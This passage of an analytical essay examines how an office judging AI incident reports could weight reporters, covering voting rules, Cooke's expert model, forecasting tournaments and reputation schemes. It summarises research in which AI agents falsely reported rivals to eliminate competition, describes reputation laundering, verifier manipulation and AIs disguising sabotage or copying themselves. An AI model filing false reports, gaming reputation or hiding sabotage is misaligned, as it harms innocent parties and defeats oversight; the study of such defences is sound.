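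This result depends on how the system treats ties. If a tie had an even chance of producing the right verdict, the stronger voter could buy one vote for $1 and force a tie. That would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 75%, which is worth $1.50. Benhaim and colleagues state that quadratic voting can still do worse when ties keep the status quo and the status quo is equally likely to be right or wrong. This contradicts their own equilibrium conditions, because buying one vote is profitable throughout the range they give.

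The model also does not account for a developer that wants a false verdict. The best argument for quadratic prices is that they make each additional vote more expensive for such a developer, but this holds only if the developer cannot split its money or recruit helpers.

### Asking conflicted judges to stand aside

Recusal means that people with an interest in a case do not judge it. A rule against voting on contracts one has bet on would address the conflicts that Devor and the Journal found. UMA can't enforce such a rule reliably, because a voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to them. Enforcing recusal would be even harder for an AI reporting office, which would have to know about shares, salaries, consulting contracts and investments in rival developers, most of which aren't on any public blockchain.

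Recusal can also make a verdict cheaper to buy, because it removes honest voters who disclose a conflict but not an attacker who hides one. In the purchase condition, the number of tokens an attacker needs is proportional to the number of honest tokens voting. If half of UMA's 22 million voting tokens belonged to people who had to recuse themselves, a hidden attacker would need 20 million tokens instead of 41 million.

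Scout objects that people without a conflict of interest know too little. This is a real problem for AI incidents, since the people who understand a system best often work for its developer, have invested in it or compete with it. But they can give evidence without having a vote, and their statements are easier to judge when everyone knows their interests. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that expert judges need not have a conflict. The new system used the same kind of auditors as the old one, and they reported much more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

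## Weighting reporters by their past accuracy

Caps and recusal limit the influence of money, but an office still has to decide which of the remaining reporters to believe. It can look at how often each one has been right before. If it knew every reporter's accuracy, it could calculate the best possible weights. In practice it has to estimate accuracy from resolved cases, and it may have very few.

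### The best weights for yes/no reports

Suppose an office thinks an AI is as likely to have misbehaved as not, and then a reporter who is right 80% of the time accuses the AI. This reporter accuses 80% of guilty AIs and 20% of innocent ones, so the accusation is four times as likely if the AI is guilty, and the odds of guilt rise from 1:1 to 4:1. In general, an accusation from someone who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a denial divides them by the same factor.

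If the reporters' errors are independent, the office can multiply these factors together. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a weighted vote gives the same answer if each reporter's weight is

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The office upholds the accusation if the accusers have more total weight than the deniers. No other way of combining the votes is right more often. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman also derived it in 1984. It remains a standard benchmark. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses it in a method that learns to combine experts' votes, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) uses it to assess ways of governing blockchains.

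For the five reporters in the logging case, the weights are almost the reverse of their stakes:

| Reporter | Right | Log-odds weight | Share of weight | Share of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.41 | 7% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | 7% | 25% |
| C | 90% | 2.20 | 38% | 5% |
| D | 80% | 1.39 | 24% | 5% |
| E | 80% | 1.39 | 24% | 5% |

When C is right, the verdict is right if D or E agrees with C, or if D and E are both wrong but A and B are both right. When C is wrong, D and E must both be right, along with at least one of A and B. Altogether:

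0.9 × (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.36) + 0.1 × 0.64 × 0.84 = 0.931

The verdict is therefore right 93.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for an equal vote, 60% for a stake-weighted vote, and 90% for C alone.

The weighted result can go against the majority. If C and E accuse the agent while A, B and D blame the disk, the odds that the agent is guilty are (9 × 4)/(1.5 × 1.5 × 4) = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

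Most of the improvement comes from knowing roughly which reporters are accurate, since a majority vote among C, D and E is already right 92.8% of the time. Weights of *p* − ½, which need no logarithms, give the right answer 92.9% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, conjecture that these simpler weights never reduce accuracy by more than 1/16, or about six percentage points.

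### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the office knows each reporter's accuracy, that the reporters err independently, that an AI is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before anyone reports on it, and that each reporter is as accurate about guilty AIs as about innocent ones.

The office can account for unequal starting odds, if it knows them, by adding their logarithm to the accusers' side. If the AI misbehaves in 8.2% of cases, the starting odds are 0.089. When C and E accuse and the others deny, the final odds are 4 × 0.089 = 0.36, a probability of 26% instead of 80%, so the verdict changes. Berend and Kontorovich consider the starting odds easy to estimate from data. They are harder to estimate for incident reports, because nobody knows how common misbehaviour is among the cases people report.

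Unequal error rates can distort a reporter's weight. At that rate of misbehaviour, the formula would give a reporter who always says "no misbehaviour" a weight of 2.42, more than C. Keeping two records per reporter, one for guilty AIs and one for innocent ones, fixes this. An accusation then counts for ln(share of guilty AIs accused/share of innocent AIs accused), and a denial for ln(share of innocent AIs cleared/share of guilty AIs cleared). The reporter who always says "no misbehaviour" clears 100% of both groups, so each of their denials counts for ln 1 = 0.

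Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose D and E are two copies of one AI model and always give the same answer. If the office still adds up their weights, together they outweigh C, and accuracy falls from 93.1% to 85.2%, below the 90% the office would get by listening to C alone. If the office knew about the copying and counted D and E as one reporter, accuracy would also be 90%, because A, B and the shared vote of D and E could at most tie with C.

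### Weights from a short record

Accuracy estimated from a few cases can produce absurd weights. A reporter who has been right five times out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100% and a weight of ln(1/0), which is infinite, so that reporter would decide every case.

Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by starting from an assumption about how accurate reporters are in general. If every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally likely beforehand, the best weight for someone who has been right *k* times out of *m* is

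*w* = ln((1 + *k*)/(1 + *m* − *k*))

| Record | Weight from the raw percentage | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.61 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 2.11 |

A newcomer has a weight of zero, which also protects the office against Sybil attacks, because a thousand new names still have a total weight of zero. This protection would fail if the office assumed that a typical newcomer was right 60% of the time, because each new name would then have a weight of 0.41 and six of them would outvote C. The zero weight also means that the office ignores a first-time reporter who is the only witness. That is acceptable at the verdict if investigators have looked at the evidence, but it would be a bad rule for triage.

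In simulations with five reporters, Berend and Kontorovich compared logarithmic weights based on raw percentages with the simpler *p* − ½ weights. The logarithmic weights needed about 13 past cases per reporter to outperform the simple ones in one experiment, and about 60 in another, where the reporters' accuracies were drawn at random. The corrected weights were best throughout the second experiment. An office with short records should therefore use the corrected weights or the simple ones.

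### Cooke's classical model

Many reports give estimates of how often a model deletes files without permission, or how many users a fault affected, rather than yes/no answers. For expert estimates like these, Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", which weights each member of a panel by their answers to test questions. Engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies have used it for decades.

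The test questions, known as seed questions, come from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. One panel for the US Centers for Disease Control had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella (the answer was 200). For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They should believe the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

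Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of true answers that landed in a bin and *p* the share that should have, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

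The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a plausible range that covers all the experts' numbers and the true answer, plus a 10% margin on each side. If *r* is the fraction of this range that a bin takes up, the score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions.

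Suppose two experts each answer their own set of ten seed questions, and every question has a plausible range of 0 to 100. The cautious expert always answers 30, 50 and 70, and five of the true answers fall between 30 and 50 and five between 50 and 70. The confident expert always answers 40, 50 and 60, and six of the true answers fall outside 40 to 60, three on each side.

| | Cautious | Confident |
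|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| Weight | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The confident expert's ranges are half as wide, which doubles the information score, but being wrong so often brings a 300-fold penalty. An expert therefore cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

Finally, the analyst sets a cutoff for the calibration score. Experts below it get no weight, and the others are weighted by the product of their two scores. The panel's combined answer is the weighted average of their probability distributions. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

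Oddly, the model rewards luck among good experts. A calibration score is a probability, and a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one will score at least five times as high as the other about 20% of the time. If their ranges are equally wide, the higher scorer will then receive at least five times the weight.

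### Does it work on new questions?

Weights fitted to the seed questions will look good on those questions, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested them on questions left out of the fitting. For each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the panel on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

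Performance was scored by multiplying calibration by information, and the weighted panels' advantage came from information. On new questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their ranges were considerably narrower. That trade-off probably suits someone deciding how high to build a flood wall, but an office that punishes developers may prefer better calibration, even with wider ranges.

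Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If nobody had lasting skill, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the probability of the difference arising by chance was between one in a million and one in a trillion. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, at least on questions within one study. This matters because *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

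Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model did on new questions, found that performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng examined up to 40 studies and found that the weighted panels did worse on questions left out of the fitting, though these were older studies with less consistent designs. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged the model by its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Cross-validation uses separate questions to test the model but still judges it by its own formula.

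Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that used a more neutral measure, how close each panel's middle estimate came to the true answer. The weighted panel came closer than the equally weighted panel in 74% of predictions on new questions. Cooke and colleagues compared sizes of error, though apparently on the same questions that set the weights. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted panel's, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted panel that combined the experts' full distributions. So most of the improvement over averaging came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers. Performance weights raised the ratio only from 1.46 to 1.65, or about 13%.

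Calleo also criticizes the calibration score for assuming that the seed questions are independent. Suppose they all concern one AI model, and an unexpected update makes it more error-prone. The true answers then all shift in the same direction, and this one surprise makes every expert look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though this estimate depends heavily on how the dependence is modelled. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent questions.

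The cutoff may be the model's weakest part. On new questions in Calleo's simulations, weights without a cutoff reduced the panel's error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the optimised cutoff gained little or nothing, because almost all the weight went to one or two experts. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the model gave 98.2% of the weight to one of them. But the cutoff has a theoretical purpose. Critics complain that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so experts might gain by misstating their beliefs. Colson and Cooke reply that the product of the two scores becomes proper in the long run if there is a cutoff, and that the version without one lacks this guarantee. An office that drops the cutoff may therefore get more accurate results when experts are honest, but lose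 some protection against those who misstate their beliefs to gain weight.

### How forecasting tournaments combine probabilities

Forecasting tournaments offer much larger samples. From 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a four-year competition to predict political events, which a team called the Good Judgment Project won. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe how the project combined its forecasters' probabilities:

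1. It kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question, because older ones had missed the latest news.
2. It ranked forecasters by their Brier scores on resolved questions, gave them values from 0.1 for the worst to 1 for the best, and raised these to the fourth power. The best forecaster's weight was therefore 10,000 times the worst's.
3. It pushed the weighted average *p* towards 0 or 1 with the formula *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), a step called extremising.

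Extremising makes sense because forecasters often have different pieces of evidence. Suppose three people each start from even odds and reach 70%. The correct combined probability is 93% if their evidence is independent, but still 70% if they all read the same log excerpt. The formula gives 84%, between the two. An office should therefore extremise less when its reporters share evidence, and not at all when they are copies of one AI model looking at the same file.

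The formula also pushes the average away from 50%, which is a poor reference point for rare events. If misbehaviour occurs in 8% of cases and nobody has any evidence about the case at hand, every sensible reporter will say 8%. The formula turns this into 0.75%, as if the reporters had found good evidence that the AI did not misbehave. For incident reports, the office should instead push the average away from the usual rate of misbehaviour.

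Dana and colleagues measured what each step contributed on 113 questions. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used earlier, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.283 |
| Recent forecasts only | 0.249 |
| With weights for past accuracy | 0.217 |
| With extremising | 0.210 |

Weighting by past accuracy reduced the error by 13%, about as much as discarding old forecasts did. Extremising reduced it by another 3%. The test was fair because the project had set these parameters using an earlier year's data, but a new reporting office would have no such data.

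Forecasters can also be weighted by how much they improve the group's forecast. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) compared this method with weighting by absolute accuracy, using 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events, and found that weighting by contribution did better. Contribution is a particularly useful measure for AI reporters, because a reporter who repeats what the others say may be very accurate but change the group's forecast very little.

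Offices must also decide how to score reporters who change their minds during an investigation. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, notes that an average Brier score does not reflect who moved first. In one example, Bob's probabilities over four stages are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the event happens, their average scores are identical, although from the second stage on Bob only repeats Alice's previous probability. If they instead bet against each other at each stage by the Kelly rule, starting with $50 each, Alice ends up with about $59 and Bob with $41. Because they agree at the end, this result is the same whether or not the event happens. An office could therefore score reporters before it knows the truth, but Alice would profit just as much if she and Bob had both ended up wrong.

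### Testing markets against records

Betting markets also give more influence to people who have been right, since they have more money to bet. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues tested whether explicitly weighting forecasts by track record works better. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market, to polls they answered alone, or to polls they answered in teams. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members, and the experiment excluded the project's "superforecasters", the top 2%.

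In both seasons, the market beat a simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and recalibrated the result. In *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* (Scientific American), Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%. The advantage was greatest in the early stages of long questions. Teamwork accounts for part of the advantage, so the result doesn't show how much weighting by past accuracy helped on its own.

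Dana and colleagues removed that complication by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people, asking 535 market traders to state a probability with each order. The full algorithm scored 0.210 on these stated beliefs, compared with 0.227 for the market's prices, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.15). Without weights for past accuracy, recent beliefs scored 0.249, which was worse than the market. A simple average of prices and weighted beliefs also scored 0.210 and was significantly better than prices alone (*p* = 0.004), so the traders knew things that their bets had not revealed.

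Stated beliefs did better than prices when buyers and sellers were far apart on price or the answer was months away, while prices did better just before the answer arrived. Incident reports are more like the first case, because a market on one company's logs would have few traders and might take months to settle. This favours asking reporters for probabilities over making them bet.

These experiments compared records with play money, not real money. The standard test of whether real money matters is *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), which compared two websites' prices on 208 American football games. On TradeSports, people bet their own money, about $7,530 per contract. On NewsFutures, about 100 traders per game used play money, and some had built up balances 20,000 times the initial allowance.

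The sites were almost equally accurate. The average gap between the price and the outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th, while the average of all the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th. They suggest that real money gives people more reason to look for information, but that this was offset because play money gives more influence to people who have earned it by forecasting well.

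Football fans already know a great deal about the teams, so a poll of them can easily do about as well as a betting market. *Prediction Without Markets* found that the Las Vegas market was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts. For events other than sports, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money ones. Evidence about an AI incident takes effort to find, so reporters may need a reward for looking.

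None of these experiments tested forecasters who wanted a false result. Dana and colleagues note that their participants had no incentive to misstate their beliefs, and traders betting on a football game cannot choose who judges the outcome. Every question also had a known outcome, usually within months. The experiments are good evidence that track records can be used to combine honest opinions about as well as betting does, but they provide very little evidence about how well this would work for the fund with $500,000 to lose.

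### How many cases a record needs

Suppose an office wants to know whether a reporter is right 80% of the time or only 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a 60% reporter for a better one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising an 80% reporter. The standard values for these two risks are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of resolved cases it needs is approximately

((1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))/(0.8 − 0.6))² ≈ 33

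Smaller differences take longer to detect:

| Reporter's accuracy | Compared with | Resolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 33 |
| 90% | 80% | 83 |
| 70% | 60% | 142 |

These figures are for comparing one reporter with a fixed standard. If the office has to estimate the accuracy of two reporters, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, it needs about 64 cases from each to tell them apart.

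If an office investigates a tenth of its reports at random, someone who files one report a month would need more than 27 years to get 33 resolved cases, even if every investigation reached a conclusion. Only a few frequent reporters, most of them probably AI monitors, would have a reliable record.

Rare misbehaviour makes this worse. If the AI misbehaves in 8.2% of cases, only about three of the 33 will involve misbehaviour, far too few to tell how often a reporter catches it. To get 33 cases of real misbehaviour, the office would have to resolve about 400 cases. Several cases that come from one fault in one model also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, as Calleo found with seed questions.

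Atanasov is more optimistic, writing that a record of about 20 questions was enough to improve the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. This is consistent with the calculation because the project only needed its weights to be right on average across hundreds of forecasters, and a probability scored against the outcome carries more information than a yes or no. An office can therefore reasonably use short records to weight a crowd, but it should not dismiss one person's report because they were wrong in six of ten cases.

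Seed questions could shorten the wait. An office could give every reporter the same 33 closed cases with the verdicts removed and ask what happened in each. People might finish in a few days and AI monitors in minutes. The cases would have to be unpublished so that reporters couldn't look up the answers. The test would measure how well someone judges a file of evidence, but not how well they notice misbehaviour in the first place or whether they report it honestly when they have something to lose. Reporters can also build up a good record in order to misuse it, which the next section covers.

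### From minor incidents to severe ones

Most resolved cases will be minor, because minor incidents are more common and easier to investigate. But the office most needs to know whom to believe about severe incidents, such as an AI copying itself to another company's servers. If one incident in a thousand is severe, the office would have to resolve about 33,000 cases to get 33 severe ones.

Research on expert panels gives some reason to think that skill carries over from one question to another. Cooke and colleagues' shuffling test found lasting differences between experts across questions in the same study. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, so the scores do seem to reflect knowledge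 of a field. But Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely check experts' answers to the questions that matter, because a panel is needed when nobody can observe the answer. The cross-validation results therefore show that skill carries over between seed questions, but don't show that it carries over to questions about disasters.

Severe AI incidents may also require different skills. Someone who is good at recognising full disks and expired passwords has learned that the innocent explanation is usually correct. That habit would be dangerous if an AI had disguised its sabotage as a full disk. Asking reporters whether they are qualified for such cases probably won't help much, because in the Good Judgment Project self-rated experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than others.

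Suppose C, one of the five reporters, is right 90% of the time on minor incidents but only 60% of the time on severe ones, while each of the others is as accurate on severe incidents as on minor ones. If the office uses the weights it learned from minor incidents, its verdicts on severe ones are right 80.0% of the time. An equal vote would be right 81.5% of the time, and the correct weights for severe incidents would raise that to 84.7%. So a single reporter whose skill doesn't carry over can make record-based weights less accurate than an equal vote.

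An office could protect itself by keeping separate records for different kinds of incident and by moving the weights closer to equal when a case is unlike those used to set them. It could also use past severe incidents and near misses as seed questions. The 19 out-of-scope actions from the UK AI Security Institute's tests would be good candidates, but one model was responsible for nearly all of them, so they would test who can recognise dangerous behaviour in other models much less well than 19 independent cases would.

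## How reporters game a track record

Unlike the forecasters and experts in the previous section, many people and systems that report AI misbehaviour have something to gain by misleading others. Weighting reports by past accuracy makes a reporter with a good record more believable, even when the next report is false. A dishonest reporter therefore has reason to build up a good record, repair it after a lie, or abandon it and start again under another name.

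### AI agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied AI agents that compete with one another and may report one another for breaking rules. They built three simulated environments:

- In the advertising environment, agents promote products on a social network. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
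- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake with 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 per round, and if they take too many, the stock collapses and everyone's income ends. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest statements about catches.

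Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. An agent could report any number of others, with a reason for each report. An agent removed for misbehaviour earned nothing from then on.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. In some runs, the researchers had finetuned (further trained) the bad agents on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting, and the good agents on the same amount of good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents were models with a hostile prompt. One prompt told them to win at all costs, another added a hint that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and a third told them outright to use reports to eliminate rivals.

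Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, though nobody had trained or told the bad agents to report falsely. One bad agent reasoned that another agent's product competed with its own and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt saw the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found more false reports when they increased the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples.

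In the fishing environment, the same kind of agents reported mostly truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these agents were also acting out of self-interest. An advertiser gains votes when any rival is removed, but a fishing agent benefits most from removing those that overfish. If so, a record of honest reports made when honesty served the reporter's interests is weak evidence of how that reporter will behave when it doesn't.

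Some of the reports counted as false were probably true, because the rule-breakers were labeled using a fairly cheap model, GPT-5 mini, which missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a stronger model found. This error would affect good agents' reports too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

### Five ways to handle a report

The researchers then compared five mechanisms:

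1. Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
2. Checked sends each report to a verifier, a very small language model called Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier compares the accused agent's last three rounds of actions with the rules and answers 0 (no violation), 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 (violation). Only a 1 removes the agent.
3. Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
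4. RepVote gives each reporter a reputation *ρ* = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* is the number of their reports that the verifier has upheld and *f* the number it has rejected. Each report adds its author's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The verifier examines the case once that score reaches 2/3, and everyone who contributed to the score then has their reputation updated.
5. EscRepVote penalises repeated false reports more heavily. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, so *ρ* = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

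In both reputation schemes, a newcomer has a reputation of 2/3, exactly enough to trigger a check. A reporter's record affects only whether the verifier checks a case, not what the verifier decides.

To score the mechanisms, the researchers tracked what share of the rule-breakers and what share of the innocent agents each one had removed by the end of every round. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold:

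| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Advertising, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
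| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

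EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, though first in only four. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse the system, because such agents file so many false reports that Backfire removes them. But Backfire also removes good agents that make an honest mistake, and with finetuned agents in the chatbot environment it did worse than chance.

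Checked, which keeps no records, beat both reputation schemes in the advertising and chatbot environments when the bad agents had only been told to win. These agents filed fewer false reports, so there may have been little for a track record to detect. RepVote did much better than EscRepVote with finetuned agents in the fishing environment. Most reports there were accurate, so EscRepVote's heavier penalties probably fell largely on honest errors.

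Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers reran EscRepVote with four random starting points instead of eight, its score for chatbots told to win fell from 3.93 to 3.13. Changing the penalty factor from 3 to 5 raised the original score to 6.61, and a factor of 7 lowered it to 3.64, which they attribute to chance. The results support EscRepVote as a cautious choice for an office that doesn't know what kind of liar it faces, but they don't show that it is the best defence against any particular kind.

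### Reputation laundering

Reputation laundering means filing accurate reports to offset false ones. RepVote makes this easy. A reporter with ten valid reports and three false ones has a reputation of 12/16 = 0.75, still above a newcomer's, and can continue at that rate indefinitely. In the long run, a reporter can file one false report in every three without falling below a newcomer's reputation.

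A fixed penalty makes laundering harder but doesn't stop it. If every false report counts as three, the tolerable share of false reports falls from one in three to one in seven, but a patient liar can still file any number of them by filing enough true ones.

EscRepVote makes each lie more expensive to offset than the last. With ten valid reports and one false one, the reputation is

12/(13 + 3) = 0.75

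With ten valid reports and three false ones, the penalties add up to 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, and the reputation falls to

12/(13 + 18) = 0.39

The number of valid reports needed to stay at 2/3 therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of false ones:

| False reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

A reporter who files 1,000 reports and whose reputation never drops below 2/3 can include 333 false ones under RepVote, 142 with the fixed penalty, and only 17 under EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote any steady rate of false reports eventually drives the reporter's reputation to zero.

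Liars with low reputations can still trigger a check together. The suspicion score adds up reports, so two reporters with reputations of 0.39 are enough. The proof doesn't cover groups of reporters, or individual reporters who adapt their strategy to their current score.

Escalation limits how often someone can lie, but not how much harm one lie does. A reporter with 100 valid reports about trivial faults and one false report about a serious incident has a reputation of 0.96. The fund in the logging case would be $480,000 better off with a wrong verdict, so it could easily afford to hire people to find 100 trivial faults first. Under EscRepVote, this record would only guarantee that the verifier looked at the fund's false report. But if judges weighted reporters by log-odds when reaching a verdict, the 100 correct reports would give the fund a weight of 4.6, about twice that of C, the best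 of the five reporters. This is another reason to keep separate records for minor and severe incidents.

### How honest reporters lose standing

The proof that any steady rate of false reports destroys a reputation applies equally to honest mistakes. EscRepVote counts the total number of rejected reports, not just their share, so it penalises people who report often:

| Share of reports upheld | Reports until reputation falls below 2/3 |
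|---|---|
| 90% | about 20 |
| 95% | about 107 |
| 99% | about 3,200 |

An AI monitor that files 50 reports a day and is right 95% of the time would fall below a newcomer's standing on its third day. The experiments lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this problem to develop fully. An office could count only each reporter's last 100 reports, but a launderer could then file five false reports in every hundred forever.

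A reporter's track record also depends on how hard their cases are. Someone who reports only obvious faults might be right 99% of the time, while someone who investigates subtle sabotage might be right 80% of the time. After four valid reports and one false one, the second person has a reputation of only 0.60. The scheme doesn't penalize silence, so it encourages reporters to avoid hard cases, which may include the incidents an office most needs to hear about.

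Reputation also depends entirely on the verifier. If it misses 10% of real violations, a reporter who is always right will appear to be right only 90% of the time, and will lose standing after about 20 reports. The verifier upholds a report only if it answers 1, so an accurate report seems to count as false when the verifier is uncertain. The verifier sees only three rounds of the accused agent's actions and none of its reasoning, which makes slow or well-hidden misbehaviour especially risky to report.

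Liars may gain from the same weakness, because the verifier reads the reporter's stated reason. A persuasive false report could both cause a removal and improve the liar's record. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the verifier directly, but their experiments did not test this.

### A public registry where a review costs less than a cent

Unlike the experiments, ERC-8004 has neither a fixed population nor a verifier. It is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and has been in use since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any account except those of the agent's owner and operators can publish a score for it. These scores are reports in the sense used here, and another agent might consult them before hiring the agent being scored.

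A few accounts write much of the feedback. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents and found 980 feedback records from 197 addresses. One address had written 645 of them, almost all automated checks of whether agents were online or could be trusted. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, reported 505,567 feedback submissions from 21,872 addresses on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. On one of these blockchains, Gnosis, a single address had written all the feedback.

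Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
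| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

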